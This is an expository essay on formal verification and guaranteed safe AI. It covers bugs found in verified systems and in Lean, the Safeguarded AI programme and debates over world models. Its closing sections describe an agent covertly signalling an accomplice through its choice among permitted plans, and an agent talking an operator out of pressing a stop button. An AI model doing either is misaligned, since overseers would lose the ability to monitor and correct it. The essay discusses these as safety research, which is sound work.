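*Negative testing* checks that verification fails when it should. The DeepMind researchers also ran their system on old versions of Signal with known flaws. Schneier (2026) reports in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* that the system identified the flaws and showed that those versions could not be verified. If it had accepted them, that would have meant the specification was too weak.

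Auditors can compare verified code with an existing program that does the same job, if there is one. In Andrews and Zhang's project, each Lean copy must give the same results as Python itself on tens of thousands of inputs before the agents attempt any proofs. A second agent that didn't help write the copy reviews the result. The Anthropic project also produced a verified interpreter for part of Python. Its results matched CPython's on 99.95% of 1.7 million randomly generated programs, and the differences were known edge cases. An agent's designer usually has no such reference program to compare the agent with.

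### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

Verified software has failed even with careful human authors. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several computers, which follow a *protocol*, a set of rules for keeping the copies consistent. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code, testing it with a network and file system that misbehaved in permitted ways, and checking whether bugs in one system also occurred in the others.

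| Kind of failure | Where | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | network messages | 5 | Verdi expected to read a whole request at once, and crashed when only part had arrived |
| Interface | files | 3 | Verdi erased its old snapshot of the data before the new one was safely on disk |
| Interface | size limits | 3 | one computer fell 500,000 requests behind, and sending it the missing entries crashed another |
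| Specification | statements to be proved | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Tool | verification software | 3 | IronFleet's build program accepted any program if the prover crashed |

The *interface* is the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. The proofs relied on assumptions about this code, and some of those assumptions were false. Nine of the 11 interface bugs made servers crash or hang, which is serious for systems meant to keep working when one computer fails.

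Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated the gap in IronFleet's specification by deliberately changing seven lines so that the server no longer discarded duplicate requests. The program still passed verification. If such a server handled bank transfers and the network delivered a request twice, it could pay twice. IronFleet's developers replied that the property they had proved did not, as they understood it, include protection against duplicates, and they added a comment to the code saying so.

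The other specification bug was in a test program for Chapar. The program was supposed to check that anyone who could see a post announcing a photo could also see the photo. By mistake, it checked the post a second time, so the check could never fail.

The bug in the build program shows how two small errors can make verification meaningless. The program ran the verifier, searched its output for the error count, and stopped reading there, so it missed a later message that the prover had crashed. IronFleet's copy of the prover crashed on startup because it came with incompatible libraries. As a result, the verifier approved even programs claiming that false is true.

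The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for mistakes in the verified systems' protocols, but found none. They also reviewed a year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs. Of the 555 bugs in their sample, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The comparison is rough because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. Results for compilers are similar. According to Ringer and colleagues, a testing tool found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, but none in the verified parts of CompCert.

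Fonseca and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. A mistake in verified code survives only if a second mistake in the specification or the verifier hides it, while a single mistake in the interface code is enough to crash the server.

### Recent failures in Lean

A test in April 2026 had similar results. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes fuzzing a verified implementation of zlib written in Lean. Weissenbacher (2026) pointed out in reply that the program itself had no memory errors in 105 million executions. The fuzzing did find two other problems. The first was that an attacker could make the program unusable with a suitable input, which was a specification failure because no theorem ruled this out. The second was a tool failure, a buffer overflow in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that a compiled Lean program needs to run. This overflow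 could also affect other Lean programs.

Several more failures followed in the proof checker. In July 2026 Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean's kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to a release note from Lean (2026), a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could make the kernel accept any theorem, although such a program already had cruder ways to do this. The bug did not affect comparator. Less than a week later, Lean's developers fixed the flaw that Ramana Kumar had found, which did get past comparator. Then Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean accepting a very short "proof" of a theorem that had taken Claude 13 million lines to prove. The bug that allowed this was in every stable version up to 4.33.1.

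None of these failures came from hardware, but nobody was looking for hardware faults. Fonseca and colleagues excluded the processor and the operating system from their search, and the Anthropic project assumes that the processor behaves as modeled.

### Proofs about machine code

One response to these failures is to reduce the trusted base by proving properties of the finished machine code instead of the source code. People then don't have to trust the compiler, the runtime or a formal description of the programming language, because the proof is about the code that the processor runs. The Anthropic and Signal projects worked this way. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports what a security company believes is the first published proof of this kind to cover a whole Linux process on x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V but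 run far more of the world's software.

Such a proof could have caught several of the bugs above. The buffer overflow in Lean's runtime would have blocked a proof of memory safety for the whole program, since the runtime is part of the machine code. A proof that the Verdi server never crashes would also have failed, because reading half a request crashes it.

The second example depends on the model of Linux. If the people who wrote the model also believed that a single read always returns the whole request, the proof would succeed and the server would still crash. Keles therefore thinks proofs about machine code solve only a small part of the problem, because the models of the processor and of Linux are themselves large and need checking. But many programs can share these models, so one careful review can benefit all of them. In the 2017 study, by contrast, each system had its own interface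 code, and each set of developers could make its own mistakes.

### What cheap proofs change for agents

The effort of writing proofs is no longer a good reason to leave an agent's ordinary code unverified, including its planner, the filter that checks its actions, the program that installs successors, and the code that passes commands to the motors. Verifying the motor code matters a great deal because most of the bugs Fonseca and colleagues found were in interface code of this sort. Changing the code is also less of a burden, because when a new version breaks the old proof, an agent can write another if the theorem is still true.

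Making proofs easier to write helps much less with learned parameters, where most of the work is calculation. Proving a planner correct also doesn't make it run faster.

Someone must also still choose which theorem to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. In one case they discuss, Boris Cherny, head of Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Opus 5.5 to formalise some of the company's software, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes for real bugs. Tolmach and Klaus call this good news but point out that it does not settle whether the software is now correct. The project on 123 libraries avoided much of this difficulty because fuzz tests supplied its specifications, and "does not crash" means the same thing for every library. For an agent that acts in the world, "does not harm anyone"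 has no such ready-made definition.

Making proofs easier to produce may even weaken the redundancy that made the earlier systems reliable. Suppose one AI model writes the program, the specification and the proof, and misreads a requested limit of 5 as 50. The mistake is then in both the program and the specification, so they match and the checker accepts the proof. A second model might make the same mistake if it had similar training. A person who writes or at least reads the theorem provides a more independent check, but people can read only so many theorems. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold, and wants people to replace that phrase with a statement of which properties of which program have been proved and what the proof assumes.

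## Stating safety and modelling the world

Stating that a program never crashes requires describing only the program and the machine it runs on, but stating that an agent never injures anybody also requires describing the people around it and how its actions affect them. A type checker can confirm that a proof fits such a statement, but not that the description is true.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, introduced the name *guaranteed safe AI* for a family of designs that make this description an explicit part of the system. Each design combines a world model, a specification written in terms of that model, and a verifier that checks the AI system against the specification. Their definition requires that

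- the specification reflects which risks society accepts, ideally after public deliberation;
- the verifier gives a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or a bound on the probability of failure;
- the world model covers every future effect that matters to the specification, and errs on the side of caution where it cannot be exact.

The formal version uses four objects:

- A policy π takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability for each possible next action.
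- A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what happens next.
- A specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair (π, m).
- A verifier computes or estimates a range for ψ(π, m), and the system passes if this range is acceptable.

The model returns a set of distributions because people often don't know the right probabilities. Suppose a robot on a loading dock has an unknown chance of slipping, at most 1 in 1,000 per step. The model then includes every slip probability from 0 to 0.001. If ψ is the chance of completing ten steps without a slip, the verifier can return the range from 0.99 to 1, since 0.999¹⁰ is about 0.99. A designer who accepts a 1% risk can use the robot. Botta and colleagues' viability test, which ignores probabilities, would reject the robot if a slip led to a dead end.

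Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | a trained black-box simulator | the intuitions of human judges | improvised tests |
| 2 | learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | standard tests |
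| 3 | causal models that experts have fully audited | hand-written rules for limited properties | randomised tests |
| 4 | models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law | logic that uses neural networks for some concepts | automated attacks from outside |
| 5 | none, because the specification covers all possible worlds | parts written by AI and audited by people | automated attacks that also use internal states |
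| 6 | | hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | a method that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | everything people might want, in all contexts | levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | level 7, with a bound on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | a sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The speed limit on `control` does well on this scale, since its proof is short enough to read and the limit holds in every possible world. But it can do without a world model only because it concerns speed commands and not collisions. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish specifications that relate inputs to *outputs* from those that relate inputs to *outcomes*, and any specification about outcomes requires a world model.

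That model may be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most ε per step, a proof covering n steps gives a real-world guarantee of only (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one decision per second and ε equal to one in a million, the guarantee is about 92% after a day and practically zero after a year. The paper therefore recommends a monitor like ModelPlex's and a backup controller like Simplex's. A designer can also let each approval expire, so that no proof has to cover a long period.

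One could instead try to make the agent's policy readable and prove things about it directly. Dalrymple and colleagues suspect this will often be harder than modelling the world, just as a strategy for playing chess well is much more complex than the rules.

### Provably safe systems

A year earlier, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had proposed something bolder in *Provably safe systems*, and they called it the only path that guarantees safe and controlled artificial general intelligence. People would define formal limits on what may happen in the world, and even an AI system that nobody understands would have to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends. This applies the idea of Necula and Lee's proof-carrying code to actions instead of programs. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) explained that "provable" here means that the laws of physics make the harm impossible.

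The proposal extends to hardware. Sensors, memory and processors would each come with a physics-based proof that they meet their specification and reveal tampering, and engineers would assemble larger systems from these parts. Possible early products include a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens and AI chips that stop working after a set date or outside a permitted area. Goldhaber and Omohundro, in *Provably Safe AI*, describe the proposal as part of the broader guaranteed safe AI family.

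### Safeguarded AI in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple designed and first directed. Nora Ammann, the current director, sets out its aims in *Safeguarded AI* (2026). The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a *gatekeeper* that verifies its outputs.

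The programme has since changed direction twice. In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the part that would have trained specialised AI models to use the programme's tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the last four or five leading models had exceeded expectations, so many of the required abilities would probably arrive anyway. The £18 million set aside for this work went to an open-source toolkit for modelling and proof.

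ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA had intended the programme to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chatbot. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, this plan relied on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which has proved false. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is now less likely.

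A funding call open until 1 July 2026 sought teams to build and verify security-critical components, and other teams to attack them. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids and water systems that now communicate over the internet. A firewall needs a much simpler world model than a power grid because it deals mainly with digital messages.

The programme runs until the end of 2027. Like Tolmach and Klaus, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions. One strand therefore develops tools that help people audit them, for instance by generating edge cases, and another studies how the people affected could agree on acceptable risks.

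### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Dickson, who is sceptical of near-term guarantees, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers verified software for the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. But according to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk in such missions, and the proof did not cover the other risks.

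Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that predicting exactly what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a whole body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Scientists would also have to measure the body's starting state, and a map of one millionth of a human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes.

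Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model needs to be sound but not exact. A model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees is sound if the temperature really stays below 50, even though it leaves the exact value open. Omohundro gave a similar answer with the example of a weight on a spring. If the weight has mass m, position x and velocity v, and the spring has stiffness k, then without friction the energy

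E = ½mv² + ½kx²

never changes. Since ½mv² cannot be negative, x can never exceed √(2E/k) in either direction. With k = 4 and E = 8, the weight stays within 2 units of the centre forever. The proof involves no simulation, and it needs only an upper limit on the energy at the start, so this also answers the objection about starting states.

The reply works when someone can find a quantity like energy that limits everything else. A commenter doubted that anyone would find one for a brain-sized neural network. Omohundro agreed that intelligent systems are hard to predict in detail and suggested constraining what they can do instead.

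For viruses, Ammann suggests asking only whether a virus can enter a human cell. Researchers would model each viral protein with each human cell-surface protein in a tiny patch of membrane. If no pair allows entry, the virus cannot infect anyone. Ammann concedes that science cannot yet do this, and that the test would reject some useful gene therapies. The test also misses other harms, since a sequence that encodes a poison can be dangerous without entering human cells.

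In a comment on Ammann's article, Zac Hatfield-Dodds called the claim that such approximations can be both sound and informative "risible", and asked for a demonstration. Hatfield-Dodds also argued that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This second criticism is mistaken, because the guarantee depends on the model and the monitor is there to detect signs that the model has failed.

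### The DNA synthesiser

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk given in a personal capacity, Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model and a verifier only shift the problem to showing that the model matches reality, and that it might be better to study the threats directly. The main example is Tegmark and Omohundro's DNA synthesiser. Hatfield-Dodds took them to mean that the machine must prove each sequence safe for humans, which would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

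Omohundro answered that they had meant something much simpler. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the theorem would be

> for every request r, if the machine synthesises r, then r is on the list.

Proving this requires no biology, but the board still needs it to judge sequences. If the board approves a dangerous sequence, the theorem remains true and the machine makes the sequence. Researchers would also have to wait for approval before making anything new. The list is still an improvement if the danger is an AI system ordering a known pathogen, because the system would have to deceive the board or break the machine.

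Dickson also notes that a customer cannot easily tell whether the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. It may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor, and inspecting every transistor is impractical. Ammann proposes tamper-resistant hardware, along with cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system. These measures make substitution harder, but customers must then trust whoever made the hardware.

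### Whether verified tools can replace general AI

Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for making general AI safe. Ordinary programs will not match machine learning at the tasks it does best, so companies will keep using learned systems. A tool that only answers questions is also easy to turn into an agent. Someone can ask it for the best next action, take that action, report the result and ask again.

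In reply, Omohundro argues that an AI system that accepts formal problems and returns solutions with proofs can solve any problem people want solved. Critical infrastructure would refuse any action without a proof, so the loop would do no damage there. This protects only systems with such a gatekeeper, and only against harms that someone has specified. ARIA's change of plan also supports Hatfield-Dodds on the commercial point, since companies did release powerful general-purpose systems without gatekeepers.

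The two sides agree on more than the tone of the debate suggests. Hatfield-Dodds thinks it is impossible to reason formally about the parameters of large models. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that the guarantees concern a formal model of the world, and that a verifier checks what the large AI system produces. Ammann also doubts that the approach suits chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. It is a better fit for electrical grids and supply chains, which are scientifically well understood. The two disagree mainly about how many valuable tasks are more like managing a grid than holding a conversation, and that depends on the specification.

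### A memory-safe parser

A *parser* is a program that reads data in some format and works out its structure. Suppose that the first byte of a message gives the length of the text that follows. An attacker writes 200 there but sends only 3 bytes of text. A careless parser copies 200 bytes anyway, and 197 of them come from whatever is next in memory, perhaps a password. The theorem that excludes this is

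> for every input s, and at every step of parse(s), the program reads and writes only memory that belongs to it.

A dependent type can enforce part of this by requiring a proof with every read:

```
read : (s : Bytes) → (i : Nat) → (i < length s) → Byte
```

A parser that doesn't check the position it reads will not compile, because nobody can prove that the position is always within the message. The required theorem covers every input, so it assumes nothing about who sent the message or why. This makes it one of the easiest kinds of security theorem to state, and AI systems have already proved similar ones for many libraries.

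The theorem assumes that the memory chip keeps what the program stores. An attacker can break that assumption on some chips by reading one row of memory so rapidly that bits flip in the next row. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people have hacked formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware. Like most of the library proofs, the theorem also does not cover correctness, so a parser that reads a payment of 10 as 100 can satisfy it.

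### An insulin pump

An insulin pump should keep a patient's blood glucose between about 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. The theorem would be

> for every patient, meal and sensor error that the model allows, glucose stays between 70 and 180 at all times.

The antibiotic device that Daggitt and colleagues verified had only an upper limit, so a dose of zero was always safe. With insulin, both too much and too little are harmful, and the pump cannot remove a dose once it has been delivered.

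In a simplified example, a patient has just eaten, and without insulin glucose would settle somewhere between 170 and 210. Each unit of insulin lowers it by an amount s, which for this patient is between 30 and 50. A dose of u units is safe if it works in both of the worst cases:

- 170 − 50u ≥ 70, so u can be at most 2.
- 210 − 30u ≤ 180, so u must be at least 1.

Any dose between 1 and 2 units therefore meets the specification. But exercise makes the body more sensitive to insulin. If the pump gives 2 units and the patient then goes for a run that raises s to 70, glucose could fall to 170 − 140 = 30, which is dangerously low. A monitor might detect the fall, but stopping the pump would not remove the insulin already in the body. The backup would have to be something else, such as an alarm that prompts the patient to eat sugar.

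The designer could follow Ammann's advice and use a more cautious model. If s may be anything from 30 to 110, the first condition allows at most 0.9 units, while the second still requires at least 1. No dose satisfies both, so no proof exists. A more cautious model is more likely to be true, but it can also make the specification impossible to meet. The designer then has to measure the patient more precisely, ask about planned exercise, or accept a weaker guarantee, such as a probability of at least 95% that glucose stays in range.

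A dose given after a large meal may also come too late to keep glucose below 180 if food raises glucose faster than insulin lowers it. The upper limit therefore depends on an assumption about what the patient eats, which a single dessert can violate. A blocked tube would violate a different assumption, that the patient receives the dose the pump has recorded.

All these failures are specific enough to study. Doctors can measure how much exercise changes s, and engineers can test how often tubes block.

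### An assistant that never helps anyone cause harm

For a general assistant, the theorem would be

> For every user, every conversation and every way events could unfold, no answer from the assistant causes harm through what the user does with it.

This requires a definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues offer one as a starting point. In their definition, each outcome has a score between 0 and 1, and each situation has a default score. An action causes harm if its outcome scores below the default and another action would have led to a better outcome.

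Suppose a sick person takes the wrong medicine on the assistant's advice and ends up at 0.4, while correct advice would have led to 0.9. The advice caused harm if the default is 0.7, but not if it is 0.3, which might represent the untreated illness. Somebody has to choose a default for every situation in which people ask for advice.

The definition also depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a user wants instructions for making a poison, and either of two assistants would provide them. If one had refused, the user would have asked the other, and the victim would have died anyway. Under the simple form of the definition, neither answer caused the death. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a full definition of causation is more complicated, and that theirs would be hard to apply to a complex world model.

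The theorem also needs a model of users. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing people by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for every behaviour in the set. This can work for a car, whose designer may assume that pedestrians move in any direction at up to some maximum speed. An assistant's users can do far more with its answers. One might ask for help with the grammar of a letter and then use the letter to defraud a pensioner. Almost every useful answer violates the specification if the model includes such people, but leaving them out means the theorem does not cover the users it was meant for.

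Assigning a probability to misuse does not solve this either. A designer might estimate that one user in 100,000 would misuse a certain answer, but a determined attacker rewords the question until the assistant gives the answer that does the most damage. The insulin pump's assumptions can also fail, but changes in a patient's body are not chosen to make them fail.

Designers can still prove narrower properties, for example that the assistant never sends a customer's records to an outside address. These are properties of outputs, and existing filters and typed plans enforce some of them.

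### Aims, honesty and obedience to correction

An agent's aims are separate from its outputs and their consequences, so two agents can give the same answers in every test and still want different things. A gatekeeper does not need to know what an agent wants, and Ammann describes guaranteed safe AI as a way to contain an advanced system, not to change its goals. But aims matter wherever the specification has gaps, because an agent with harmful aims will look for the most damaging action the specification permits, which a well-meaning agent might never come across.

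An agent could also hide a message in its choice among permitted answers. If 1,024 plans pass the check, choosing one can convey 10 bits to an accomplice. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The agent can then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Most practical problems have many good solutions, so Ammann would also accept a limit on how much information the choice can carry.

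*Honesty* can mean saying only what is true or saying only what one believes. The first relates outputs to the world, and a designer can enforce it where a checker exists, for instance by accepting mathematical claims only with proofs. To check the second, a verifier would have to find out what the agent believes, which Dalrymple and colleagues say is difficult for black-box models.

*Obedience to correction* is partly a property of outputs. "The motors stop within a tenth of a second of the stop signal" can be proved about a small piece of fixed code between the agent and the motors, whatever the agent has learned. "The agent never prevents anyone from sending the signal" is a claim about consequences. It would have to rule out an agent that talks its operator out of pressing the button, which requires a model of the operator.

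Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a way to give the agent itself a reason to accept correction. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a person and an agent share the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. Suppose the agent thinks that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the agent first lets the person decide, and the person makes the right decision with probability q, the average is

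0.6 · 10 · q − 0.4 · 10 · (1 − q) = 10q − 4.

Asking is better whenever q is above 0.6. If the agent becomes 95% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9 and asking is worth 10q − 0.5, so asking is better only if q is above 0.95. One can prove that such an agent defers to people only by assuming that they are reliable enough, and the reliability required rises with the agent's confidence.
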